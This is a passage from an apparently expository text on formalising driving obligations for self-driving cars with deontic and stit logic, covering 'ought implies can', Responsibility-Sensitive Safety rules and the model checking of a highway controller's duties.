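Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that this formula is invalid. The car can have a duty now to ensure that A holds at the next moment, but have no duty to ensure A when that moment arrives. In their counterexample, one action is optimal and guarantees the outcome, but the agent takes the other action and reaches a moment where it has no such duty. Our tree has the same structure. At m1 the car ought to ensure XS, but on s3 the next moment is m3, where it has no duty to ensure S.

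The law does hold if the agent acts optimally. Suppose the car brakes at m1, which is an optimal action. The car's duty at m1 means that every optimal action guarantees XS, so braking does. All the histories through m2 belong to braking, so S is true on all of them at m2. Every action at m2 therefore guarantees S, and the car ought to ensure S at m2.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. The proof shows that the duty carries over only because S is now settled, which makes it one of the empty duties we tried to get rid of. With the repaired ought, a car that has braked has no duty at m2 to stop in time, which is sensible, since it has already discharged that duty. A real duty can then remain only if the car has neglected it. For example, if the lorry were far enough away that hard braking at m3 would still stop the car in time, the car would still have a duty at m3 to stop.

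A duty can also lapse while the agent is still able to fulfil it. Suppose an electric car passes a cheap charging station. If it charges there, the journey is worth 10. If it drives on, it can later make a long detour to another charger, worth 2, or go straight home on a nearly empty battery, worth 6. At the first station, the car ought to see to it that it charges at some point, because charging now is the only optimal action. Once it drives on, it can still charge at the other station, but going home is now optimal, so the duty lapses. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also give a counterexample of this form. The result is reasonable for a duty that rests on costs and benefits, but a driver who leaves the scene of an accident still has a duty to report it even if reporting has become inconvenient.

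They also discuss someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow. If she doesn't go today, we would say that tomorrow she ought to go. They derive this in two ways, but neither captures the reason. One derivation assumes that she acts optimally today, in which case her visit tomorrow is already settled. The other comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it uses a model in which all her optimal actions guarantee the second option whenever she has skipped the first and can still take the second.

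The difficulty begins a step earlier, when she can still go on either day. Suppose a visit is worth 10 whichever day she goes, and no visit is worth 0. Going today guarantees 10, while skipping today leads to 10 or 0, depending on what she does tomorrow. Going today is therefore better than skipping, so she ought to go *today*, although going tomorrow would be just as good. To say that she may choose the day, we have to compare strategies. "Go today" and "skip today, then go tomorrow" are equally good and better than never going, so she ought to follow one of them. If she skips today, only the second strategy is left.

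### Duties that come from breaking a duty

At m3 the car can't stop in time, but it should still brake hard. Braking hard has the value 3 and not braking 0, so this is its duty in the dominance sense. The car has it only because it broke its duty at m1. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation of the kind that we couldn't write down when the box stood for duty. Now we can:

keeps speed → X⊙[car cstit: brakes hard]

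This is true on every history through m1. If we replace "brakes hard" with "speeds up", it becomes false on s3 and s4, because the car has no duty at m3 to speed up. The formula works because the old duty and the new one belong to different moments. It doesn't help when both duties apply at the same time, as in the white fence example. Van Berkel therefore notes that a logic of time offers no uniform solution to the problem.

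The conditional ought that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define would not work here, because it requires a present action that guarantees the result. No action at m1 guarantees that the car will brake hard later, since the car chooses whether to brake hard only at m3.

Such duties also require more than two values. Suppose an engineer marks each history as acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0). If both collisions get 0, the car at m3 has no duty to brake hard, because none of its options there is better than another. If the engineer gives the slow collision 1 to restore that duty, s1 and s2 must also get 1, or braking at m1 would no longer be better than keeping speed. But then the car at m2 has no duty to wait instead of turning back. With the values 10, 8, 3 and 0, the car has all three duties.

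Van Berkel proves the general point with an example in which two people, John and Paul, ought to try to work things out. If either doesn't try, both ought to get help from friends, and if both try, they ought to thank each other. No assignment of 0 or 1 to each whole history makes all these duties hold while leaving John and Paul able to violate them. Earlier work had shown that two values are enough when the logic can't refer to time. They aren't enough when it can, and an engineer who gives every violation the same penalty leaves the car without guidance after the first violation.

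### Dilemmas and self-inflicted inability

Philosophers have also attacked "ought implies can" directly. In 1962 E. J. Lemmon argued that people sometimes both ought and ought not to do something. If I ought to do A and ought not to do A, he reasoned, then I ought to both do A and not do A, which is impossible, so "ought" doesn't imply "can".

Van Berkel replies that the contradiction comes from another principle, which says that if I ought to do each of two things, I ought to do both. I may be able to do each but not both. A logic without that principle can accept both dilemmas and "ought implies can". One can also restrict the principle to duties the agent can fulfil together, and add that an agent who can't fulfil both ought to fulfil at least one.

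This reply has a drawback for the dominance ought. Suppose our car must swerve left and hit a cyclist (value 5), swerve right and hit a pedestrian (value 5), or go straight on and hit both (value 0). The two swerves are optimal, so the car has a duty to spare at least one person, but no duty to spare the cyclist in particular or the pedestrian in particular. It could not have both of those duties without also having a duty to spare both people, because actions that all guarantee A and all guarantee B also guarantee both. Someone who thinks that the car owes something to each person, and will wrong one of them whatever it does, can therefore keep "ought implies can" but must give up the dominance ought.

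The speeding car illustrates the other common objection, that an agent shouldn't be able to cancel a duty by making itself unable to fulfil it. Van Berkel takes a similar case from Vranas, in which somebody has to hand in an essay by a deadline but doesn't start writing it until an hour before. Vranas defends "ought implies can" and accepts that duties can lapse over time.

A defender can say that the car broke its duty at m1 and is to blame for that. We can also give the car a separate duty to stay able to stop:

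⊙[car cstit: X∃[car cstit: S]]

This is true at m1 on our tree, because braking leads to a moment at which the car can ensure S and keeping speed does not. It expresses the familiar rule that one should drive slowly enough to stop in time. A car that breaks this rule has already done something wrong, even if the lorry then moves off and there is no collision.

This is a good answer for cars, where the wrong action and the collision are seconds apart. It is more awkward for promises. If I promise to repay a loan in a year and gamble the money away tomorrow, the defender has to say that I break my duty tomorrow and have no duty to repay when the loan is due. Van Berkel leaves open how to distinguish an agent that is unable to do its duty from one that has deliberately made itself unable, and suggests that "ought implies can" may be a rule with exceptions.

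### What people say

*An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) states the principle as a universal claim: for any agent and any act, if the agent ought to do it, the agent can. The paper lists Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit among the philosophers who accept the principle, and says that most of those who accept it think it is true because of what "ought" and "can" mean. If so, evidence about how ordinary people use the words is relevant, and several groups have collected it.

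In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, Buckwalter and Turri (2015) report eight experiments on whether people still attribute a moral obligation to someone who can't fulfil it. They varied the type of inability in the first three experiments, and the seriousness of the consequences and the duration and extent of the inability in later ones. They also varied the moral vocabulary of the questions. Participants repeatedly said that the agent had the obligation despite the inability. However, ability affected judgements of blame, and the results were different for a non-moral obligation. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that commonsense morality rejects "ought implies can".

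Vladimir Chituc and colleagues obtained a narrower result in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016). In the first of three experiments, participants read about a man who is unable to keep a promise. Most said that he ought to keep it, but only if the inability was his own fault. The speeding car suggests the same pattern. Going by these results, people would say that a driver at m3 ought to stop if he got there by speeding, but not if his brakes had failed without warning.

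The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. If ordinary morality simply ignored ability, it shouldn't matter whose fault the inability was. It did matter, perhaps because people who say "he ought to keep his promise" are partly expressing blame. They may also mean that he had a duty earlier and broke it, which a defender of "ought implies can" accepts. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to ask separately what the man ought to have done before and what he ought to do now.

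In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) replied to Buckwalter and Turri with a series of studies. They argue that problems in the design of the original experiments produced Buckwalter and Turri's result. When they improved the design, participants judged that obligation does depend on ability. So people's answers seem to depend a good deal on how they are asked, and the experiments don't yet show whether the ordinary meaning of "ought" includes ability.

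The dominance ought implies "can" by definition, so the question doesn't arise for it. The experiments are relevant to how readers will understand the word "ought". Someone who reads in an accident report that the car "had no obligation to stop" may well conclude that it did nothing wrong, so the report should also state at what moment this was true and what duties the car had before then.

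## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: writing driving rules as obligations

So far we have assigned values to histories and worked out which duties follow. Engineers often have to work in the other direction, starting from rules in plain English and deciding which duties they express. For self-driving cars, the best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed them for Mobileye, a supplier of self-driving technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to prove that a car makes safe decisions instead of inferring it from test drives. To show by driving alone that a car causes at most one death in a billion hours, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever the software changed.

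The proof can't be that the car will never have an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it, which in our terms means that the action guarantees no accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no such action, because its neighbours can always drive into it. So they set a lower aim, that a car should never be part of the cause of an accident and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. This is their interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, and they turn it into five rules:

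1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Don't cut into another lane recklessly.
3. Right-of-way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Behind each rule is some mathematics. For rule 1 it is a safe following distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then about 29 metres. If we put no limit on how hard the front car might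 brake, the distance rises to 54 metres, because the rear car must treat the front car as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues want regulators to help set these numbers.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to brake as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves exactly enough room for the rear car to do this without hitting the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this for cars travelling along a road, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

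RSS has had most of its influence through standards. Intel brought it to a working group of the engineering association IEEE as a starting point, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. IEEE published the resulting standard in 2022 and has since prepared an amendment. The standard lists the minimum that safety models must assume about how other road users may behave, and explicitly doesn't guarantee safety. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* also mentions a Chinese industry standard based on RSS. Intel stopped maintaining its open-source RSS software in August 2025, according to the notice on *ad-rss-lib*, but researchers still use the rules. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS as widely adopted but its distances as deliberately conservative. To follow the rules, a car must also notice what is around it. As *A Comprehensive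 Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead may break rule 1 however well it plans.

### "Do not hit someone from behind"

What Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues prove about rule 1 is a "will" statement with a condition: a car that responds properly will not hit the car in front, provided that the car in front brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. To turn the rule into an "ought", we have to decide what the car ought to see to. Let F mean that the car hits the one in front. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider two formulas:

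- ⊙[car cstit: ¬F], the duty to ensure that there is no collision
- ⊙[car cstit: ¬[car dstit: F]], the duty not to deliberately ensure a collision

| Situation | Ensure no collision | Don't deliberately ensure a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Every optimal action guarantees no collision | The duty holds | The duty holds |
| A collision is inevitable | The duty lapses | The duty holds, and every action fulfils it |
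| No action guarantees a collision or its absence | The duty lapses | The duty holds, and every action fulfils it |

The second row is easy to get wrong. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote in 2020 that when a collision is inevitable, the duty to ensure no collision stays in force, while the other formula removes the duty. A year later they reversed this, as the definitions imply. The duty to ensure no collision lapses because the car can't have a duty to do the impossible. The other formula keeps its duty in force because nobody deliberately sees to what is already settled.

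Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call the weaker duty *refraining*. Strictly speaking, an agent refrains from something only if it deliberately sees to it that it does not deliberately see to that thing:

[car dstit: ¬[car dstit: F]]

A car refrains from crashing only if it could have taken some other action that would have ensured a crash. A car that is bound to crash therefore doesn't refrain from crashing, and neither does a car that can't make a crash certain.

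The third row of the table is the usual case in traffic, at least over a long journey. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the car would then repeatedly violate the duty to ensure no collision "in a rather trivial way". But by their own definition the car doesn't have that duty, because no action guarantees safety. They prefer the weaker formula here because a faster, lower-level controller can still avoid collisions later.

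But the weaker formula forbids very little. Suppose our car is following a van on an icy road, and can either close the gap to two metres or drop back to a hundred. Either way, a collision is possible but not certain. Both actions therefore fulfil the duty not to deliberately ensure a collision, and the duty to ensure no collision doesn't apply, so neither formula gives the car a reason to drop back.

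Under RSS, a car that keeps the safe distance has a strategy, called the proper response, that guarantees it won't hit the van as long as the van behaves as assumed. So rule 1 is best understood as a duty to *stay able* to avoid a collision, like the speeding car's duty to stay able to stop before the lorry. "Able" has to cover strategies here, since the proper response may take many moments.

Rule 5 contains the word "can", and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave it out as too vague to formalize, but Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues define the word. If another car has failed to respond properly, our car must take evasive action whenever some manoeuvre would avoid the collision without breaking our car's obligations towards anyone else, assuming the other car carries on as it is. This "can" is weaker than a guarantee because the other driver may do something else, so a car may have a duty to avoid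 a collision even though no action of its own guarantees that it will.

### "Right-of-way is given, not taken"

Let p mean that the car drives through a junction, and G that all the others give it right of way. The car *takes* the right of way if p is true and G is false. The obvious translation of rule 3 is that the car ought to see to it that this doesn't happen, which is the same as

⊙[car cstit: ¬p ∨ G]

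Now suppose that the road is wet and the car is going to slide through the junction whatever it does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show what then follows:

1. The car has the duty, so every optimal action lies inside |¬p ∨ G|, which is |¬p| and |G| taken together.
2. The car drives through on every history, so |¬p| is empty.
3. Every optimal action therefore lies inside |G|, which means that the car ought to see to it that everyone else gives way.

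They call this unreasonable, because the car has no control over the others. But under the dominance ought, a car never has a duty it can't fulfil. If no action of the car guarantees G, the conclusion is false, and the same proof shows that the car didn't have the original duty. So the duty not to take the right of way lapses when the car starts to slide. The odd result is a problem only for an engineer who wants rule 3 to hold at every moment.

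Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the formula with a more passive one, in which g means that the car has been granted the right of way and □ means "always along this history":

⊙[car cstit: □(¬g → ¬p)]

So the car ought always to see to it that it doesn't drive through unless it has the right of way. This wording is closer to how people think about the rule, but it doesn't block the proof, because "if not g, then not p" is equivalent to "not p, or g". If the car will inevitably be in the junction at the next moment, it again follows that the car ought to see to it that it has the right of way by then.

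We could avoid this by taking the approach from rule 1 and requiring only that the car not *deliberately* ensure that it drives through without the right of way. The sliding car fulfils that duty as long as the others may still give way, but so does a car that shoots into the junction hoping that everybody else will brake.

The formula's effect also depends on what g means. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues describe a car approaching a green light while another is stuck in the junction, and hold that the approaching car should brake if it has enough room. If g meant "the light is green", that car would comply with the formula by driving into the stranded one. So g has to mean that the other road users have actually let the car go first.

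If every car obeys the formula by waiting, nobody moves. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a duty for all the cars as a group, to see to it that one of them gets the right of way:

⊙[all cars cstit: g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ …]

As with Anna and Ben, a group can have a duty that none of its members has. If four cars reach a crossroads together and each waits for the others, the group has failed in its duty, although each car has satisfied the formula for individual cars. An engineer who programs only one of the cars can't solve this without a convention for who goes first.

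### What the car may do

The drivers of those four cars need to know what they *may* do, as well as what they ought to do. In the logic of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a car has permission for A if it has no duty to ensure the opposite:

P[car cstit: A] = ¬⊙[car cstit: ¬A]

This is true if at least one optimal action leaves open at least one history on which A is true. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that it means the car "can ensure A without violating any obligations". On the icy road in ordinary traffic, the only optimal action is "merge if a gap opens", which leads to a lane change on h3. The car therefore has no duty to ensure that it stays in its lane, so it has permission to change lanes.

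But the only action that *ensures* a lane change is "merge firmly", and it violates the car's obligation to see to it that the follower doesn't have to brake, because it leaves open h6, where the follower brakes. So the car has permission to change lanes but can't ensure that it does without violating an obligation. If we remove the firm merge from the tree, the car can't ensure a lane change at all, yet it still has permission to make one. Permission therefore doesn't imply ability in this logic, although obligation does.

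The explanation does fit a stronger formula:

P[car cstit: [car cstit: A]]

The car has this permission if some optimal action guarantees A. Every optimal action fulfils all of the car's duties, so a car with this permission can ensure A without violating any of them. On the icy road, the car doesn't have this permission for changing lanes, but it does have it for changing lanes if a gap opens.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use permission to express a sixth rule, which they find in the text of the RSS proposal. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues want cars to drive assertively enough to keep traffic moving, and they consider it over-cautious to wait for a gap so large that no other driver has to adjust. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated this into a duty not to wait deliberately. In 2021 they translated it into a permission, which is better because Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues call the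 cautious interpretation "valid, but not useful", so a driver who waits breaks no rule.

Let W mean that the car doesn't move over until the others have given it the right of way. For a car that wants to change lanes, the permission then amounts to

¬⊙[car cstit: [car dstit: W]]

In words, the car has no duty to wait deliberately. This is false on our icy road in ordinary traffic, because waiting for a gap is the only optimal action and the car could have pushed in instead. An engineer who wants an assertive car has to change the values. Suppose a smooth firm merge (h5) were worth 6 instead of 3. "Merge firmly" would then range from 0 to 6 and "merge if a gap opens" from 5 to 10. Neither would beat the other, so the car would be allowed to wait or push in. This change would also remove its duty to spare the follower from braking.

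This permission conflicts with rule 3 as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalize it. If the car has a duty never to drive on without the right of way, every optimal action guarantees that it doesn't. Every optimal action then also guarantees W, provided the others give way at least a moment before the car moves. If the car could push in instead, it therefore has a duty to wait deliberately, and the permission is false. The two rules are compatible mainly when the car has no choice but to wait, in which case the permission is useless.

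The problem is that g has two meanings. In rule 3 it means a right that the car needs before it may go, and in the assertiveness rule it means a courtesy that the car needn't wait for. RSS uses distances to separate the two. For example, a car on a side road may pull out in front of a car with priority as long as the car with priority can still stop in time.

### Refraining from refraining

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also argue that RSS lets a car facilitate accidents between others. In RSS, a car works out its proper response to each other vehicle separately, and they take this to mean that it need not consider collisions between two other cars. But a driver who keeps braking for no reason may make the car behind keep braking too, until a third car hits that one from behind. A driver who suddenly cuts across two lanes may startle a nearby driver into hitting someone else.

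Let E be an accident between two other cars, and let D stand for [car dstit: E], which is their formula for facilitating it. On their reading, RSS allows a car to refrain from refraining from D. But refraining from refraining is the same as doing, so RSS allows D. The equivalence is a theorem of Horty's, and we can prove it in three steps:

1. Whether D is true depends only on the car's action, so each action makes D true on all its histories or on none. At least one action makes D false, because an agent that deliberately sees to something always has an alternative, as we saw when we introduced dstit.
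2. The car refrains from D if its action makes D false and some other action would make it true. If there is an action that makes D true, the car therefore refrains exactly where D is false. If there is none, it never refrains.
3. The car refrains from *refraining* if its present action is not a case of refraining and some other action would be. If no action makes D true, this never happens, and D is false everywhere as well. If some action does, the car fails to refrain exactly where D is true, and by step 1 it has another action by which it would refrain. Either way, the car refrains from refraining exactly where D is true.

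The proof is sound, but both premises are doubtful. In the passages that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite, Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues explain that a car can calculate its limits for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest without contradiction. That is a claim about calculation, and it doesn't imply that anyone may cause a crash. Their stated aim is that a car should never be part of the cause of an accident. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have still found a gap, because every limit the definitions place on a car, even on its evasive manoeuvres under rule 5, concerns a possible collision between that car and someone else.

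The other premise is that to facilitate an accident is to guarantee it. Here is the example of the braking driver:

| | Third car keeps its distance | Third car follows too closely |
|---|---|---|
| **Our car keeps braking** | No crash | The cars behind crash |
| **Our car drives steadily** | No crash | No crash |

Braking leaves open a history without a crash, so D is false in all four cases. Our car doesn't deliberately see to the accident, even when its braking triggers it. It follows from step 2 that the car never refrains from doing so either, and from step 3 that it never refrains from refraining. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the behaviour that worried Shea-Blymyer and Abbas. It applies to a car that could make the crash certain, for example by shoving one vehicle into another, which we can object to without the theorem.

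### Could the car have prevented it?

Our car could have prevented the crash in the table by driving steadily. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a definition of responsibility based on an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurs and the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. By this definition, our car is responsible for the crash, and so is the third driver, who could have prevented it by keeping his distance. Jiang and Naumov call such cases *diffusion* of responsibility and warn that each party may blame the other.

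The definition covers the braking driver, but it leaves out some agents who deliberately see to an outcome. Jiang and Naumov describe a prisoner on death row who gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse at the same time, each has guaranteed the execution, but neither could have guaranteed clemency. The same thing happens if two cars park on opposite sides of a narrow street and either one is enough to block a fire engine. Each deliberately sees to it that the fire engine can't get through, but neither could have ensured that it got through. By Jiang and Naumov's definition nobody is responsible, which they call a responsibility *gap*. The crash between Anna and Ben also leaves a gap, and in that case neither driver saw to the crash.

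The definition can also pick out the wrong driver. When Naumov was a child, his uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could no longer prevent the collision, but the uncle could have prevented it by driving on. Under Jiang and Naumov's definition, therefore, only the uncle is responsible. Under RSS, the lorry driver would be responsible instead, because a lorry that can't stop in time is following too closely. The disagreement comes partly from when the model begins. If it began a minute earlier, the lorry driver could have prevented the collision by dropping back, and both drivers would be responsible.

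Even then, the uncle would share the responsibility for a crash that he set off by driving carefully. To clear him, we have to ask what he ought to have done as well as what he could have prevented. The dominance ought can draw this distinction. In the table with the braking driver, suppose that steady driving is worth 10 whatever the third car does, and needless braking is worth 9 without a crash and 0 with one. Steady driving is better in both columns, so our car ought to see to it that the cars behind don't crash:

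⊙[car cstit: ¬E]

Now suppose a pedestrian has stepped into the road. Braking is worth 10 if the third car keeps its distance and 5 if it doesn't, and driving on is worth 0 either way. The car ought to brake, and it has no duty to ensure that the cars behind don't crash. If they do crash, the car has broken no duty, but it is still responsible by Jiang and Naumov's definition because it could have prevented the crash by running the pedestrian over.

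## A highway controller: checking what the car is obliged to do

Once an engineer has written driving rules as obligations, she needs to know whether a particular car has those obligations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a program that checks this, and tried it on a controller that another researcher had designed for entering and leaving a highway.

*Design of a Hybrid Controller for Autonomous Vehicles Driving on Automated Highways* (Girault, 2004) presents a two-layer controller designed to let cars merge safely without communicating with each other or with the road. The upper layer is a finite-state machine that determines when the car enters the highway, merges, yields or exits, and the lower layer sets the car's acceleration. Girault proves that if every car has this controller, no collision can occur, and every car either merges or has to drop out at the end of the merging lane.

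Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model only the upper layer. Its states include the start, being on the highway, passing an entry junction and reaching the exit. A car that has dropped out is in a state called "do not enter". There is also a collision state, which the car can reach from almost any other state, because a driver without the controller may drive recklessly. Girault's proof assumes there are no such drivers, so it doesn't conflict with the results below.

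### How the program finds an obligation

In each state the car has one or more actions available, and an action may lead to several next states. Each transition between states has a weight. If we start in some state and follow every possible transition, the machine unfolds into a tree like the ones we have been using. States become moments, and each endless path through the machine becomes a history.

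A separate rule turns the weights along a history into its value. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest three such rules: a sum in which later steps count for less, the long-run average, or the smallest weight. If the weights are times to collision, for example, the smallest one shows how close the car ever comes to a crash. A plain sum wouldn't work, because if all the weights are positive, every endless history has infinite value and no action beats any other.

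If a history is valued by the discounted sum or the average of its weights, the car's duties in a state provably don't depend on how it got there, but they can if the history is valued by its smallest weight. For example, after a near miss with one second to spare, no history can be worth more than 1, so a cautious and a risky way of driving on may be equally good.

To find out whether the car ought to see to some outcome, the program takes five steps:

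1. It lists the actions available in the present state.
2. For each action, it builds a version of the machine in which every history begins with that action. This restricts only the first step. If the car later returns to the same state, it has all its actions again.
3. It calculates the best and the worst value that a history in this version can have.
4. It discards every action whose best value is lower than the worst value of some other action.
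5. It uses an ordinary model checker to test whether the outcome is true on every history that begins with one of the remaining actions. If so, the car has the obligation.

The machine has infinitely many histories, so the program can't write out the whole tree for step 3. With the discounted sum, it finds the best value by calculating as if the car could choose both its actions and their results. To find the worst value, it reverses the sign of every weight and repeats the calculation.

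Suppose our car is passing an entry junction while another car is joining the highway, and that each step counts half as much as the one before. A weight that repeats at every later step then adds its own value to the total, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

| Action | What happens | Weight of first step | Weight of each later step | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | The car drives on behind the other | 4 | 4 | 8 |
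| Yield | The car drives on in a slow queue | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Don't yield | The car drives on ahead of the other | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Don't yield | The cars collide | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values for yielding range from 6 to 8, and those for not yielding range from 0 to 5. Since 5 is less than 6, the program discards the option of not yielding. Neither history that begins with yielding contains a collision, so the car ought to see to it that there is no collision. If the first step of getting ahead had a weight of 3 instead of 1, the values for not yielding would range from 0 to 7. The program would then keep both actions, and the car would not have this duty.

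Step 4 doesn't quite match our definition of "beats". For example, when the casino pays the gambler to refuse, refusing beats gambling, but the program would keep both because the best value of gambling is equal to the worst value of refusing (both are 10), not lower.

A more serious difference is that the program compares each action's whole range of values, without separating the cases by what other agents do. As we saw with the two drivers on the one-lane road, this can hide that one action is better in every case. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) prove that the range test finds the optimal actions, but the proof works only if there are no other agents to consider.

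Both differences make the program keep too many actions, so any unconditional duty it finds is genuine, but it may miss some. The error is more dangerous for permissions. A permission is the absence of a duty, so when the program misses a duty, it may report a permission that the car doesn't have.

### Having a duty and meeting it

The program finds that the car at the junction has a duty to prevent a collision. It doesn't find that the car will yield, because the machine allows the car either to yield or not to. If the car doesn't yield and gets ahead without a crash, it has still broken its duty.

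A negative result is just as easy to misread. Here it means that the car doesn't have the duty, so the car can't be breaking it, whereas in ordinary model checking a failed test usually means that the machine can do something it shouldn't.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas divide the work between two people. The system designer makes sure the car has the right obligations, and the control engineer then builds a controller that meets them. They put the designer's job first because there is no point in meeting the wrong obligations. For the engineer's job, we would have to know which action the car's software selects in each state. If it always selects an optimal one, the car meets all its obligations. But if the software follows other values, the check shows only what the car ought to do according to the designer's weights.

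### A duty that holds only off the highway

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first checked three "missions": that the car can get onto the highway at some point, that it can reach the exit within four steps, and that there is a future without a collision. All three hold, but each requires only that a suitable history exists, which is the weakest of our readings of "will". They remark that a logic like ATL might be more appropriate. In ATL one could ask whether the car has a *strategy* for never colliding, and on this machine it has none, because a reckless driver could defeat any strategy.

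They then checked whether the car ought to see to it that there is never a collision. This obligation holds only in the state "do not enter". In every other state, each action allows a history in which somebody hits the car, so no action guarantees that there is never a collision.

Even in the exceptional case the duty is trivial, because a car that has dropped out can't reach the collision state whatever it does. The repaired "ought" excludes outcomes that are already settled, so under it the car wouldn't have this duty in any state.

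Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested whether the duty holds on the assumption that all goes well. In this conditional version, *if* there is never a collision, the car ought to see to it that there is never a collision. It fails in the same states, even though it sounds almost like a tautology.

This follows from the definition of conditional obligation. Suppose driving on leads either to a safe journey worth 8 or to a crash worth 0. Under the condition that there is no collision, we ignore the crash when we rank driving on against other actions. But if driving on ranks best, it must still guarantee the outcome on *all* its histories, including the crash. The condition affects which actions are optimal, but it doesn't give the car any more control over the other driver.

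To check conditional duties, the program searches for suitable histories by brute force, so over ten steps, with three possible transitions from every state, it might have to try 59,049 sequences. This method works only if a fixed number of steps is enough to show whether the condition is true. "There is never a collision" isn't such a condition, since no number of safe steps proves it. But we don't need the program for this result, because whichever actions are optimal under that condition, none of them guarantees that there is no collision.

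In every state except "do not enter", the car has no duty to ensure that there is no collision even at the next step. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that every action could lead to a collision.

Their diagram is confusing here because it labels "collide" as a separate action. If the car could choose whether to collide, it could guarantee at least one safe step by choosing something else. Their explanation requires that the other driver may hit the car whatever it chooses, but their definition of the machine doesn't allow two different actions to lead from one state to the same next state. An engineer modelling this would therefore need a separate collision state for each action.

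### A second car and different weights

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the machine so that the car can merge either "civilly", which means it will always yield to later traffic, or "uncivilly", which leaves it free not to yield. They also added a second car, whose driver normally avoids collisions. A crash can now happen only if the first car refuses to yield *and* the other driver is determined to be aggressive.

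At the start, the car still has no duty to ensure that there is never a collision, even though it could guarantee this by always yielding. As with the car that waited for the van to leave room, the possibility that the car itself will later refuse to yield counts against its present action under the definition.

At the entry junction, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave yielding such a high weight that it was the only optimal action, and the car now has a duty to ensure that there is no collision at the next step. Unlike the duty in the "do not enter" state, this one isn't empty, because the car could break it by refusing to yield. But the duty depends on an assumption about the other driver. The engineers have only removed the histories on which that driver hits a car that yields, without improving the car's brakes or sensors.

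They also checked two permissions at the junction. Under the assertive permission from the driving rules, the car has no duty to wait deliberately for the right of way. The aggressive permission allows it to deliberately ensure that it goes ahead without the right of way.

| At the entry junction | Original machine | Second car, yielding weighted heavily | Second car, not yielding also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
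| Duty to ensure no collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| Assertive permission | Yes, but trivially | No | Yes |
| Aggressive permission | No | No | Yes |

On the original machine, the car at the junction waits for the right of way whatever it does. It therefore never waits *deliberately*, and that is the only reason it has the assertive permission. When the model includes the second car and yielding is the only optimal action, our car has a real choice and a duty to wait, so it loses the permission.

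To restore it, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the weights so that not yielding was optimal too. The car then had both permissions, but it was no longer obliged to prevent a collision at the next step, because one of its optimal actions could now lead to a collision. Raising the weight of getting ahead from 1 to 3 had the same effect in our example.

No choice of weights could give the car both the duty and the aggressive permission. Not yielding is the only way to go ahead without the right of way, and it may end in a crash. If it is optimal, the car doesn't have the duty, and if it isn't, the car doesn't have the aggressive permission. The engineer would have to add a third action, such as going ahead only while the other driver can still brake comfortably. If this were the only optimal action, the car could have both the duty and the permissions, assuming the other driver does brake.

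Changing the weights can also unintentionally affect a permission. Suppose the car is an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. On the original machine, it is permitted to reach the exit within four steps of the start, although a reckless driver could still stop it.

Suppose that, on the modified machine, an ambulance has merged civilly and could exit at the next step. If "civil cruising" is the only optimal action, every optimal history includes at least one more step on the highway, so the ambulance is obliged not to exit at the next step, even with a patient on board. It may still be permitted to exit a little later, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rightly find the result ethically difficult. The weights that make a car drive considerately in ordinary traffic aren't suitable for an emergency. One remedy would be to add separate emergency states with their own weights.

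### When "can" means "can guarantee"

On the original machine, then, a car on the highway has no duty to avoid collisions. This follows from the definitions, but we would not excuse a driver from that duty merely because someone else might have rammed him. We could restore the guarantee by keeping the car out of every situation in which others could hit it, much as the "do not enter" state does, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the car would then have to stay in the parking lot.

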